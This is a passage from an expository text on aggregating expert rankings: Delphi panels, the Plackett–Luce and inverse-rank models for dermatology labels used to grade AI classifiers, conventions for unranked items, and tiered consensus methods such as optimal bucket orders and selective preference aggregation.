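Dalkey also found that the average error of first-round answers rose with their spread. Agreement between people who haven't consulted each other is therefore some evidence that they are right. Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence, because feedback narrows the spread even when nobody has learned anything.

Anonymity removes some social pressure, but panellists can still see the majority's view. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review research in social psychology and find that pressures towards consensus remain, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. In a forecasting experiment, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, 2023) found that group size affected how likely people were to change their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved.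 They also warn that when panellists share a bias, the apparent consensus can make people more confident in the biased view.

It is hard to say how far this applies to five engineers. The review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* notes that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in, for example, the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback, and suggests that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better. Arvan and colleagues' panel is closer to that ideal than panels of students guessing at almanac facts, because its members were professionals who exchanged reasons. An engineer who had missed a special case in snippet 8 could learn of it from someone else's comment. But the feedback concentrated on pairs the experts disputed, so a mistake that all five shared would have gone into the ground truth without discussion.

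Arvan and colleagues define the ground truth as how a broad population of software engineers would compare the snippets if one could ask them all. Five engineers are a small sample of that population, and after two rounds of persuading each other, their rankings are no longer independent. Their final W of 0.93 therefore overstates how well another panel would agree with them, and the first-round W of 0.74 is a better guide. Repeating the correlations with the first-round rankings would show whether the conclusions about the fourteen measures depend on the discussion.

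## Six dermatologists and one skin lesion

The five engineers ranked every snippet, but a dermatologist looking at a photograph of a lump or a rash will name only a few of the hundreds of conditions they could rank, and may leave those tied. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied what happens when researchers merge lists like these into a single answer and use it to grade AI systems.

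The main example is a skin lesion that six dermatologists diagnosed from photographs. The top diagnosis under the usual merging rule is haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. But most of the six named melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and it would have come first without one particular dermatologist.

### How a diagnosis becomes a ranking

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that might explain what a doctor sees. Bhatnagar (2019), in *Measuring clinician-machine agreement in differential diagnoses for dermatology*, describes it as a ranked list and contrasts it with the yes-or-no questions that AI systems usually answer. In the data that Stutz and colleagues used, each dermatologist searched a standard medical vocabulary, chose one or more conditions, and gave each a confidence score. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), the source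 of the data and the merging rule, gives the scale as 1 to 5. Researchers then mapped the chosen terms to a list of 419 conditions.

The scores put a dermatologist's conditions in order, and conditions with the same score share a tier. The dermatologist labelled A2, for example, put haemangioma first, with melanoma, melanocytic naevus (an ordinary mole) and ecchymoses (bruising) tied for second. Stutz and colleagues place the 415 conditions A2 did not name in one last tier, so they treat the list as a coarse ranking of all 419 conditions rather than an incomplete one. That makes sense here because a dermatologist who suspected another condition could have added it. On other panels an omission can mean other things, as the next section explains.

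After this step the scores themselves play no part. One dermatologist's 4 may express the same doubt as another's 2, so adding up the scores would give extra weight to people who like the top of the scale. Dropping them has a cost, since scores of 5 and 1 produce the same ranking as scores of 3 and 2, although the first dermatologist seems much surer of the order. (Whether confident raters are more often right is a matter for a later section.)

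### Inverse rank normalisation

The merging rule is called inverse rank normalisation. If a rater puts a condition in tier i, together with others so that the tier holds n conditions, the condition scores

1 / (i × n)

The first tier is therefore worth 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and the conditions in a tier split its points equally. Conditions the rater didn't name score 0. The rule adds up each condition's points across the raters, then divides by the total for all conditions so the results sum to 1. The division doesn't change the order.

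Neither A0 nor A1 put haemangioma or melanoma alone in first place, and their lists add less than a point to either condition.

| Dermatologist | Conditions named, likeliest first (braces mark tiers) | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 and A1 together | – | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A2 | {haemangioma}, {melanocytic naevus, melanoma, ecchymoses} | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A3 | {haemangioma, melanoma, skin tag} | 0.33 | 0.33 |
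| A4 | {melanoma} | 0 | 1.00 |
| A5 | {haemangioma}, {melanoma}, {melanocytic naevus} | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 2.83 | 2.33 |

Haemangioma wins by half a point, but this result depends on which dermatologists assessed the lesion. Without A2, melanoma leads by 2.17 to 1.83. Without A5, the two conditions tie at 1.83.

The weights are also a convention. Stutz and colleagues call them fairly arbitrary, and they object in particular to how the rule handles ties. Another of their cases, a rash that four dermatologists diagnosed, shows why:

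| Dermatologist | Conditions named | Psoriasis | Drug rash | Eczema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | {psoriasis}, {drug rash} | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A1 | {drug rash, eczema}, {psoriasis} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A2 | {psoriasis}, {T-cell lymphoma, eczema} | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A3 | {drug rash, eczema}, {T-cell lymphoma} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

A1 considered psoriasis less likely than drug rash or eczema, yet all three get half a point from A1's list. If A1 had tied three conditions for first place, psoriasis would have outscored each of them. Splitting the points stops an undecided rater from casting several first-place votes, but it is also the only reason psoriasis leads. If every condition got the full value of its tier, psoriasis, drug rash and eczema would all score 2.5.

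Researchers have usually graded AI systems by taking the top condition as the truth and counting a system's answer as correct if its three most likely conditions include it. Stutz and colleagues tried this on the lesion with two image classifiers. Model A's three conditions were atypical naevus, haemangioma and melanocytic naevus, while model B's were haemangioma, melanocytic naevus and melanoma. Both answers counted as correct, although model A left out melanoma, a cancer that most of the panel had considered. Without A2's ranking, model A's answer would have counted as wrong.

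### The Plackett–Luce model

The alternative is to describe how dermatologists might produce their lists and work backwards. The Plackett–Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, gives each condition a strength. Stutz and colleagues call these strengths plausibilities and write them as λ. A rater picks a first condition with a probability equal to its share of the total plausibility, removes it, picks the next from what is left in the same way, and continues until nothing remains:

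probability that k comes first = λₖ / Z

probability that m comes second, given k = λₘ / (Z − λₖ)

Z is the sum of all the plausibilities. Suppose haemangioma has a plausibility of 0.4, melanoma 0.3, melanocytic naevus 0.2, and all other conditions together 0.1. A rater then names haemangioma first with probability 0.4, melanoma next with probability 0.3/0.6, and the naevus after that with probability 0.2/0.3. A5's list therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.13.

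The basic model covers only complete rankings without ties, but it extends easily to unranked conditions, which form the last tier. All their possible orders together have probability 1, so the calculation can stop after the last condition the rater named. A4 named only melanoma, and that list has a probability of 0.3.

When a rater ties conditions, the model adds the probabilities of every order the tie allows. If a rater puts haemangioma first and ties melanoma with the naevus, the second tier has probability (0.3/0.6 × 0.2/0.3) + (0.2/0.6 × 0.3/0.4), or 0.58, and the whole list has probability 0.23. A tie is evidence that both conditions are more plausible than those ranked below them, but not that either is more plausible than the other.

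A tier of ten conditions has 3,628,800 orders, so Stutz and colleagues found a way to avoid listing them. They define a quantity R for each subset S of the tier, starting with R = 1 for the empty set:

R(S) = [sum of R(S without a) over each a in S] / [plausibility of S + plausibility of all lower tiers]

The probability of the tier is then the product of its conditions' plausibilities, multiplied by R for the whole tier. In the example, R is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for melanoma alone and 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the naevus alone. For the pair, R is 5.83/0.6 = 9.72, so the tier's probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 9.72 = 0.58, as before. With ten conditions, there are at most 1,024 subsets for which to calculate R.

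With two items, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for paired comparisons, in which i ranks ahead of j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). The same formula holds for any two items in a longer list, whatever the other items are, so haemangioma ranks ahead of melanoma with probability 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

Plackett–Luce is more realistic than the usual form of the Mallows model in one way. Mallows makes all neighbouring pairs in the true order equally easy to swap, while Plackett–Luce makes swaps more common the closer two conditions are in plausibility. Its weakness is that the odds between two conditions never depend on the alternatives. A dermatologist who suspects some kind of mole may name either melanocytic naevus or atypical naevus and not bother with the other. Each omission would count as evidence against the omitted condition in the model, even though the two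 are near-substitutes.

### A distribution instead of a single answer

Stutz and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They start with a prior distribution over the plausibilities and multiply it by the probability of the observed lists to get a distribution over all the sets of plausibilities that could have produced those lists. Finding only the plausibilities that make the six lists most probable would again give one answer with no indication of how certain it is.

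No formula gives this distribution directly, so Stutz and colleagues sample from it by treating each ranking as a race. Each condition finishes after a random time, and more plausible conditions tend to finish sooner. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the order of finish follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly. For each rater, the computer draws a full order that fits the rater's tiers, then draws finishing times that fit that order. It then draws new plausibilities based on the times. The computer repeats these steps many times and discards the early rounds. Each later round gives one credible set of plausibilities for the 419 conditions, and Stutz and colleagues use 1,000 of these sets per case.

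The consensus is now a probability distribution over sets of chances. Each draw is one such set, such as 40% haemangioma and 30% melanoma, and reflects how uncertain the diagnosis is from the photograph. The spread between draws reflects how uncertain those chances are when only a few dermatologists have given their opinions. If 50 raters split evenly between two conditions, the draws would all be close to 50–50, whereas they would vary widely if there were only two raters and they disagreed.

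As a second model, Stutz and colleagues made a probabilistic version of inverse rank normalisation, which scatters its draws around the normalised scores. Model A's three conditions included the top condition in 70% of draws with Plackett–Luce and 52% with the second model. For model B, the figures were 100% and 99%. Melanoma thus came top in 30% of the draws with Plackett–Luce and nearly half with the second model, which grading against "haemangioma" hides. Even the 30% figure would matter more to a patient than which condition ranks first.

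### How far to trust the raters

The width of the distribution depends on a setting that Stutz and colleagues call reliability. It is a single number for how much the analyst trusts all the dermatologists, not a measure of how accurate any one of them is. In the second model it acts like a number of raters, and they tried values from 10 to 100. For Plackett–Luce they count each rater's list several times, because the more natural way of adding the setting would not have worked with their sampling method.

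A two-condition example shows how much this matters. Suppose that four raters compare only haemangioma and melanoma, and that before seeing their answers every division of plausibility between the two is equally likely. The table gives the probability that haemangioma is the more plausible condition:

| Times each list counts | Three of four raters favour haemangioma | Two of four do |
|---|---|---|
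| 1 | 81% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% |

The same four opinions are moderate evidence in the first row and near-proof in the last.

Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of settings because they consider it hard to fix a single one from data or medical expertise. Three dermatologists may name three different conditions because they are careless or because the photograph is unclear, and without a known diagnosis the two causes look the same. Reporting a range lets readers see which conclusions hold across the settings.

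Using a range is more honest than picking one value, but this range seems to favour trusting the raters. If the raters judge independently and the model is right, counting each list once is correct, and counting it ten times treats the panel as ten times larger than it was. If the raters share habits or training, each list should count for less than one, which repeating lists can't represent.

### How many cases are uncertain

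The full data set has 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, and Stutz and colleagues kept 1,939 of them for testing. Medical assistants took up to three photographs per case with consumer cameras. At least three dermatologists diagnosed each case, but they varied from case to case. All were board-certified in the United States or India and had 5 to 30 years of experience. High-risk cases had fewer dermatologists on average, even though those dermatologists named more distinct conditions.

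To measure doubt about the label, Stutz and colleagues find the top condition in each of the 1,000 draws. They define annotation certainty as the share of draws in which the most common top condition ranks first. It was below 99% in 59% of cases.

This figure uses a demanding threshold of 99%, and a case at 98% isn't much of a worry. Stutz and colleagues also report that at least a quarter of the cases were well below full certainty, which is probably a better guide to how many labels are in doubt. Both figures depend on the reliability setting. The finding about which cases are doubtful is more robust. The two models' certainties correlated at 0.9 across cases, and Plackett–Luce certainty correlated at 0.85 with a simple check of how often each dermatologist's list included the top choice of the others. A panel that only wants to flag doubtful labels could use the simple check.

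For comparison, Stutz and colleagues applied a similar measure to CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, with labels from about 50 people per image. Only 178 of the 10,000 test images (1.8%) fell below 99%. The paper gives 0.2%, which looks like a slip. Everyday objects are easier to recognise than skin diseases, and 50 raters leave less uncertainty than three. Both probably contribute to the difference.

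The doubt often extends to how serious the condition is. When Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, certainty about the risk level was still below 99% in 38.2% of cases. This affects any test of an AI system's performance on high-risk cases, because someone first has to decide which cases those are. The lesion is officially labelled haemangioma, a medium-risk condition, so such a test would leave it out.

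The most direct evidence that labels depend on the panel comes from comparing two panels, without any model. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* reports that when three other dermatologists relabeled 620 cases, the two panels agreed on the first diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. Pooling three opinions improves agreement, but a new panel would still have changed more than a quarter of the labels.

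### What happened to the AI systems' scores

Stutz and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers and picked four at random to compare. They scored each by how often its three most likely conditions included the top condition, averaged over the draws. At lower reliability settings these scores fell significantly, and scores against the single labels were typically too high. At a medium setting, one classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about 78 of the 1,939 test cases, between the most and least favourable draws.

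"Too high" here means higher than the models' distributions imply, not higher than biopsies would show. Part of the gap may also come from training, since the classifiers learned from inverse-rank scores, and Stutz and colleagues chose the final version of each by its accuracy on inverse-rank labels. When two classifiers are compared on the same draws, the difference between their scores could vary much less than the 4-point swing in one classifier's score, because a draw that makes a case harder for one will often make it harder for the other.

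The order of the classifiers did change when Stutz and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring a classifier's two or three likeliest conditions to match the two or three most plausible ones exactly. Scores fell dramatically, much more than certainty did. So the classifiers ranked the second and third conditions poorly, and choosing a classifier by the usual score could give a different choice from the stricter test. But the order changed because the test covered more of the ranking, which isn't evidence that doubt about the top condition alone would change it.

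Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, shows another way in which disagreement distorts a benchmark. The cases came from clinics, and the accuracies again count an answer as correct if the top three conditions include the label:

| Agreement in the panel of three | Share of cases | AI accuracy | Dermatologists' accuracy |
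|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 29.5% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agreed | 29.5% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agreed | 40.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The dermatologists clearly outperformed the AI on cases with reliable labels but did no better than it on the others. A benchmark with many disputed cases can therefore make an AI system look equal to experts. In a second data set from the same study, however, dermatologists kept an 11-point lead even when the panel completely disagreed.

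### Limits, and other ways to grade

Like the Mallows model, the method assumes that raters judge independently, which Stutz and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A unanimous panel would get a certainty close to 100% even if it were wrong.

The model also infers plausibilities from the lists alone, without the photograph, so it can't distinguish an easy case from an ambiguous one on which three dermatologists happened to agree, or identify why dermatologists disagreed. In at least 250 cases, raising the reliability setting hardly raised certainty, and Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that the cases are inherently ambiguous. But the right-hand column of the reliability table stays at 50% for any evenly split panel, whatever the reason for the split. Three careless raters who each named a different condition could produce the same plateau.

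There is some better evidence that the photographs often cause the disagreement. Stutz and colleagues informally discussed very low-certainty cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists did much worse than usual on skin images that AI models had misclassified, and identified none of the cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among them. If humans and machines both fail on the same images, the images may not contain enough information, although wrong labels could produce the same pattern.

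A more basic objection is that the method uses a statistical model to produce the answer key. Stutz and colleagues concede that even with unlimited raters, the plausibilities might not converge on the true chances. They reply that every benchmark built on expert labels already relies on some model of the experts, usually an unstated one. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers majority votes, but it doesn't help to choose between Plackett–Luce and the probabilistic inverse-rank model, which gave model A 70% and 52% on the same lesion. Outsiders can't easily investigate the difference, because data-sharing agreements keep the data private.

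Recent benchmarks have used other methods. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), which tests AI systems on rare skin diseases, still instructs its automated grader to treat one reference answer as authoritative. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, two dermatology residents judged whether each suggested diagnosis was appropriate given the information in the case. A plausible condition could count as correct even if the patient's record didn't mention it. This method removes the need for a single right answer, but people have to judge every new system's output by hand, and the residents covered only 40 cases.

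*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) grades an AI against dermatologists' answers instead of a fixed truth. For each of 78 cases, it holds out each of three dermatologists in turn and grades both that dermatologist and the AI against the other two. The AI may list only as many conditions as the held-out dermatologist did, so it can't raise its score by listing more. An ambiguous photograph lowers both scores, so the comparison is fair without a reliability setting. This method measures whether an AI agrees with dermatologists as often as they agree with each other, so an AI that shares their mistakes will still score well.

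## Short lists: what to do with items a rater did not rank

A dermatologist who leaves melanoma off a list of likely diagnoses has judged it unlikely, but a film viewer who leaves a film unrated has probably not seen it. Both omissions look the same in the data, so anyone who combines such lists has to decide what an omission means. Romano and colleagues describe three conventions for the Kemeny rule and show that the choice among them can change most of the result.

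### Three conventions for omitted items

The *missing* convention counts only pairs in which the rater ranked both items. The *tied-last* convention puts all the items the rater left out into one tier at the bottom and counts every pair, including the ties inside that tier. The *uncompared-last* convention also puts the omitted items below the ranked ones, but it ignores pairs in which the rater ranked neither item. A rater who ranks three of seven items therefore supplies 3 pairwise judgements under the missing convention, 21 under tied-last and 15 under uncompared-last.

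The treatment of unranked items can reverse a result with only five raters and three items. For example, two raters might rank a above b and leave out c, while the other three rank b above c and do not judge a.

| Pair | Missing | Tied-last or uncompared-last |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2–0 for a | 3–2 for b |
| b and c | 3–0 for b | 5–0 for b |
| a and c | no judgements | 3–2 for c |
| Consensus | a, b, c | b, c, a |

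If unranked items are treated as missing, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* agrees with every list. The other two conventions count the three raters who never judged item *a* as voting against it, so *a* drops from first place to last.

Tied-last and uncompared-last agree here because each rater left out only one item, but they can differ when raters leave out more. Suppose ten raters each name a favourite from four items, a, b, c and d. Six name a, three name b and one names c. Uncompared-last gives the order a, b, c, d. Under tied-last, the six raters who named a count as judging b, c and d equal, which outweighs the three who preferred b, so the consensus puts a first and ties the other three. This difference arises only if the consensus may contain ties, because a rater's ties have no influence on a strict ranking.

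The missing convention fits raters who did not evaluate the items they left out. In the Eurovision Song Contest, for example, national jurors rank every song except their own country's, and putting that song last would imply that they considered it the worst. Tied-last fits raters who considered everything and regard the omitted items as equal, such as a reviewer who reads every proposal, ranks the ones worth funding and rejects the rest without distinguishing among them. Uncompared-last fits raters who looked at everything and picked out the best few. Their lists show that each chosen item beats each omitted one, but not how the omitted ones compare with each other. The Plackett–Luce model treated the dermatologists' unnamed conditions this way.

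Many panels fit none of these conventions exactly, because some raters skip an item for lack of time and others because they think it is poor. The best solution is to have raters mark the items they didn't read. The analyst can then treat those items as missing, and treat the other omitted items as ranked below everything the rater listed but not compared with each other. Both conventions can be used in the same list because each only determines which pairs of items count.

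### How much the choice matters in real data

In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, 12,765 people in the European Union chose, in order, the three sources they would trust most to explain a major disaster in their area. There were seven sources to choose from. The best three-item list is scientists, environmental associations and doctors under both tied-last and uncompared-last, and simple counts of votes give the same list. The results diverge when Romano and colleagues ask for all seven sources in three tiers:

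| Convention | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied-last | Scientists | Environmental associations, doctors | Journalists, consumer organisations, government, companies |
| Uncompared-last | Scientists, environmental associations, doctors | Journalists, consumer organisations, government | Companies |

A reader would conclude from the second row, but not from the first, that people trust companies least. Uncompared-last is more appropriate here because respondents never compared the four sources they did not rank with one another. Tied-last counts those missing comparisons as agreement that the four are equal.

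The effect is much larger when raters judge only a small part of the list. Tying unjudged items last then mostly measures how many people judged each item. The MovieLens data set contains about a million star ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. When Romano and colleagues computed a top ten with unrated films tied last, they got the ten films with the most ratings, beginning with *American Beauty*. When they treated unrated films as missing, the list began with *The Godfather*, *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Schindler's List*, and only four films appeared on both lists. The result was similar for a survey in which 5,000 people each scored 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. With five tiers and the unscored sushi tied last, the four kinds scored by the most people each got their own tier, and the other 96 shared the last one.

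Coverage still has some influence under the missing convention. The ten films with the highest average rating had very few ratings, and none of them made either list. One reason is that the consensus had to be a top ten with everything else tied. Suppose 100 raters compare a and b, and 80 prefer a. Two of the 100 also rank x, above both. The best full ranking is x, a, b, with a total Kemeny distance of 40. But if the consensus may name only one winner and must tie the rest, naming x gives a distance of 100, because it ties a and b, which all 100 raters ordered. Naming a gives a distance of only 46. Romano and colleagues show that when a short list is drawn from many items, a Borda-type total largely determines which items get in, which favors items with many comparisons. This protects a top ten from a few enthusiasts, but it also excludes good items that few people have judged.

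### Raters with longer lists

A rater who ranks two items supplies one pair, a rater who ranks five supplies ten, and a rater who ranks twenty supplies 190. Under the missing convention, influence therefore grows roughly with the square of the length of the list. Yoo and colleagues consider this unfair and give an example with eleven raters and five items:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
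| 2 | A, B |
| 2 | B, C |
| 3 | C, D |
| 2 | D, E |
| 1 | B, E |
| 1 | E, D, C, B, A |

All ten short lists are consistent with the order A, B, C, D, E. That order has 10 disagreements with the panel, all of them with the eleventh rater. The order C, D, E, A, B has only 7, so it does better under the Kemeny rule, even though two of the three raters who compared B and C put B first.

To correct this, they divide each rater's distance from the consensus by the largest value it could take for the items that rater ranked. This normalised distance runs from 0 to 1 for every rater. A pair in a two-item list now has a weight of 1, and each of the ten pairs in the five-item list has a weight of 0.1. The order A, B, C, D, E scores 1, compared with 3.4 for C, D, E, A, B, so the ten short lists decide the result. Yoo and colleagues also derive a matching correlation coefficient by rescaling tau-x so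 that it reaches 1 whenever two rankings agree on all the items they share.

One objection to normalising is that a rater who judged more items has supplied more evidence. This objection is strong if the consensus is an estimate of a true order. Suppose all raters are equally reliable and each short list follows a Mallows model over the items it covers. The constant Z then depends only on how many items the rater ranked, so the most likely true order is still the one with the fewest total disagreements, counted without normalising. Dividing by the number of pairs discards information, since a careful ranking of ten items then counts for no more than a single comparison.

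But the objection depends on a rater's mistakes being no more connected than the model allows. The eleventh rater in the example contradicts everyone else on every pair they share, and may simply have sorted the list from worst to best. That single mistake would reverse ten pairs. The right weight for a long list probably lies between the two extremes, and one option is to divide by the number of items instead of the number of pairs. If the consensus is meant to be a compromise between people's preferences, equal weight per person is much easier to defend.

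Yoo and colleagues tested both distances on simulated panels of 50 raters and 12 items. Most raters ranked three to six items and stayed close to the true order, while a minority of 5% to 20% based their rankings on the exact reverse. When the minority was a fifth of the panel and ranked six to nine items each, the average correlation with the true order fell to about 0.65 for the unnormalised consensus but stayed close to 1 for the normalised one. A minority that ranked almost at random distorted the consensus much less, because its errors weren't all in the same direction.

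These simulations show that normalising protects a panel against an organised minority with long lists. They don't show that it is more accurate in general, because the raters with the longest lists were always the bad ones. If the most knowledgeable experts also rank the most items, normalising will give less weight to the best evidence. The protection matters most on open platforms, where people can gain influence just by rating more items. When the organisers assign every rater the same number of items, both distances give the same consensus.

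The normalised distance also leaves fewer rankings tied for best. In one set of simulations with 12 items and noisy raters, the unnormalised rule returned 42 equally good consensus rankings on average, while the normalised rule never averaged more than about 2. Having fewer ties is convenient, but some of the reduction may occur only because unequal fractions seldom add up to exactly the same total, so a unique consensus ranking isn't necessarily better supported.

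### When the consensus contains ties

The consensus can also leave items tied. For any pair of items, suppose x raters put the first ahead, y put the second ahead, and t tie them. Putting the first item ahead in the consensus adds 2y + t to the total Kemeny distance, and tying the two adds x + y. For that pair alone, the tie is therefore better whenever t is greater than x − y, the margin between the two sides. If no rater tied the pair, a tie can never be better.

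This rule can make a consensus useless when most judgements are ties. Before a 2015 computer science conference, 201 reviewers marked 613 papers as "yes", "maybe", "no answer" or "no" to show which they wanted to review. Most reviewers put most papers under "no answer", so ties outnumbered the margin on every pair. Romano and colleagues report that the only Kemeny consensus puts all 613 papers in one tier. They got an informative result only by requiring a top five or a top ten. The outcome also depends on treating "no answer" as a separate category. If it meant the reviewer hadn't looked at the paper, those papers should have been treated as missing from that reviewer's ranking, and the ties between them wouldn't have counted.

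The optimal bucket order is an alternative that can produce ties even when no rater used them ("bucket" is another word for tier). It starts from a table of the share of raters who prefer each item to each other item. A tiered consensus can be written as the same kind of table, with 1 for an item in a higher tier, 0 for one in a lower tier and 0.5 for a tie. The method looks for the consensus whose table is closest to the raters' table. In the earlier example, where a beats b 51–49, putting a first leaves a gap of 0.49 and a tie leaves a gap of 0.01, so the method ties them. For a pair on its own, it orders the two items only if more than 75% of the raters agree on the order.

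If someone has to choose between a and b, even a 51–49 majority for a is useful, and the Kemeny rule uses it. The tie is better if the ranking is meant to describe how divided the panel is.

An optimal bucket order can put one item above another even when support for that order is below the 75% threshold, because the other pairs also affect the result. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) gives the first exact method for finding optimal bucket orders. In its example with eight items, labelled A to H here, the best result is {A, C}, {B, D, G}, H, {E, F}, where braces group tied items. This puts A above B although only 52% of the raters do, and G above F although the raters are evenly split. G beats H by 90% to 10% and H beats F unanimously, so if G and F were tied, H could not be both below G and above F.

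### Fixing the tiers in advance

Organisers often want a particular number of tiers, such as three funding categories, or tiers of particular sizes. Aledo and colleagues use the same eight items to show what these requirements do:

| Requirement | Best result | Distance from the raters' shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | {A, C}, {B, D, G}, H, {E, F} | 10.78 |
| Two tiers of any size | {A, B, C, D, G}, {E, F, H} | 12.14 |
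| Two tiers of four | {A, C, D, G}, {B, E, F, H} | 13.14 |
| Best four, the rest tied | {A, C}, {D, G}, {B, E, F, H} | 12.66 |

Item B is in the upper group of the unconstrained ranking. When the organisers allow only four places, B drops to a tie with E and F, which were at the bottom, even though no rater has changed their mind about it. The unconstrained ranking doesn't determine which item gets the fourth place, because it ties B, D and G. In another example with ten items, the best list of six does not contain the same six items as the top of the best full ranking. A panel that needs six winners should therefore ask for the best list of six directly instead of cutting a full ranking.

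Sometimes the raters' task fixes the tier sizes. In Q methodology, a technique for studying people's viewpoints, each participant sorts statements into a grid with a set number of places in each column. Romano and colleagues reanalysed a study in which nine participants sorted 33 statements into columns of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The best consensus with those column sizes had an average tau-x of 0.247 with the participants. Allowing nine tiers of any size raised the average only to 0.253 and gave tiers of 6, 5, 1, 2, 1, 11, 4, 2 and 1. Keeping the grid therefore reduced agreement very little, and it left the consensus in a form that users of the method can read.

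The nine participants disagreed a lot, so noticeably different consensus rankings fit their rankings about equally well. A fast heuristic found a consensus ranking with an average tau-x of 0.246, almost as high as that of the best ranking, but the correlation between the two was only 0.875.

Knowing the right tier sizes doesn't guarantee the right tiers either. Romano and colleagues simulated panels of 100 raters who sorted 8 to 12 items into tiers of set sizes. When raters got about 73% of pairs right, in Condorcet's sense, the true tiers were always a Kemeny consensus. When raters got about 55% right, the true tiers were a consensus in 37.5% of panels, and when they got about 51% right, in 1%.

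### Ordering items only when enough raters agree

Fixed tiers reflect what the organisers need. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes letting disagreement among raters determine the tiers instead. The user sets a dissent parameter, τ, which must be below one half. It is the largest share of raters that any pairwise ordering in the result may overrule. The method then finds the tiered ranking that orders as many pairs as possible within this limit. It leaves items in the same tier unordered, which does not imply that they are equal.

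The algorithm has three steps:

1. For every pair of items, draw an arrow from i to j if more than a share τ of the raters put i above j or level with it. The arrow means that j may not go above i.
2. Put items in the same tier if each can be reached from the other by following arrows.
3. Order the tiers by the arrows between them, which all run from higher tiers to lower ones.

A rater who ties two items counts as disagreeing with the result, whichever item it ranks higher. The method's running time is proportional to the number of pairwise judgements, so it avoids the computational difficulty of the Kemeny rule.

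The five engineers' final rankings of eight code snippets show how it behaves:

| Dissenters allowed, of 5 | Result, easiest first | Pairs ordered, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | 12 |
| 1 | 1, 2, {4, 5}, {3, 7}, 8, 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 1, 2, {4, 5}, 3, 7, 8, 6 | 27 |

The method produces the Kemeny consensus when two dissenters are allowed. When only one is allowed, it ties items 3 and 7, whose order was the weakest part of that consensus.

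The top row shows a weakness of the method, which puts snippets 4 and 6 in one tier even though all five engineers found 4 easier. At least one engineer disputes or ties each link in the chain from 4 to 3, 7, 8 and 6, so the arrows connect all of them. The tiers preserve only 12 of the 21 pairs on which the engineers were unanimous. Wang and colleagues use a version of Borda that ties items with similar scores. It also tends to chain, because a series of small gaps can join two items whose scores are far apart.

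Kadekodi and colleagues applied the method to five real data sets. The table gives the most detailed ranking that overrules less than half of the raters on any pair:

| Raters and items | Highest dissent on a pair | Tiers | Items in top tier | Pairs left unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 journalists, 7 basketball coaches | 49% | 4 | 1 | 28.6% |
| 6 fans, 39 seasons of *Survivor* | 33% | 5 | 1 | 42.5% |
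| 5 published rankings, 20 law schools | 40% | 15 | 2 | 4.2% |
| 5 research fields, 175 computer science departments | 40% | 3 | 1 | 95.5% |
| 5,000 people, 10 kinds of sushi | just under 50% | 10 | 1 | 0% |

The method suits the law school data. It placed Stanford and Yale joint first, whereas Borda and the Kemeny rule each named a single winner. In the sushi data, it produced a complete order only by overruling nearly half of the respondents on some pairs, so a reader who saw the ten tiers without the dissent figure would greatly overestimate how much people agreed. It left the computer science departments almost entirely unordered. Departments can be strong in one field and weak in another, and chains of disputed pairs probably make the result even coarser.

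Kadekodi and colleagues also tested stability by deleting a random tenth of the pairwise judgements. On the law school data, this typically reversed 1.6% of the pairs in the Borda ranking and none in the selective rankings. But their appendix shows that the most detailed selective ranking, which had ordered 95.8% of all pairs, collapsed into a single tier after the deletion, so it had no ordered pairs left that could be reversed.

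The collapse occurs because Kadekodi and colleagues treat each missing judgement as a tie, which counts as possible dissent against either order. They prove that filling in the missing judgements later, whatever they are, can never reverse an order the method has reported. Yoo and colleagues instead count only the preferences that raters expressed.

The guarantee leaves more items tied, because the method now orders two items only if more than half of the whole panel judged the pair and agreed on it. The five raters at the start of this section never contradicted each other, yet the method would put a, b and c in one tier. If each rater ranks four of eight items at random, the average pair is judged by only 21% of the panel, so the result would normally be a single tier even if everyone agreed. The method can order more items when raters give longer top lists. The journalists each named three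 of the seven coaches, and Kadekodi and colleagues count a pair as missing only when a journalist named neither coach. The method could still order three coaches, though it left the other four tied.

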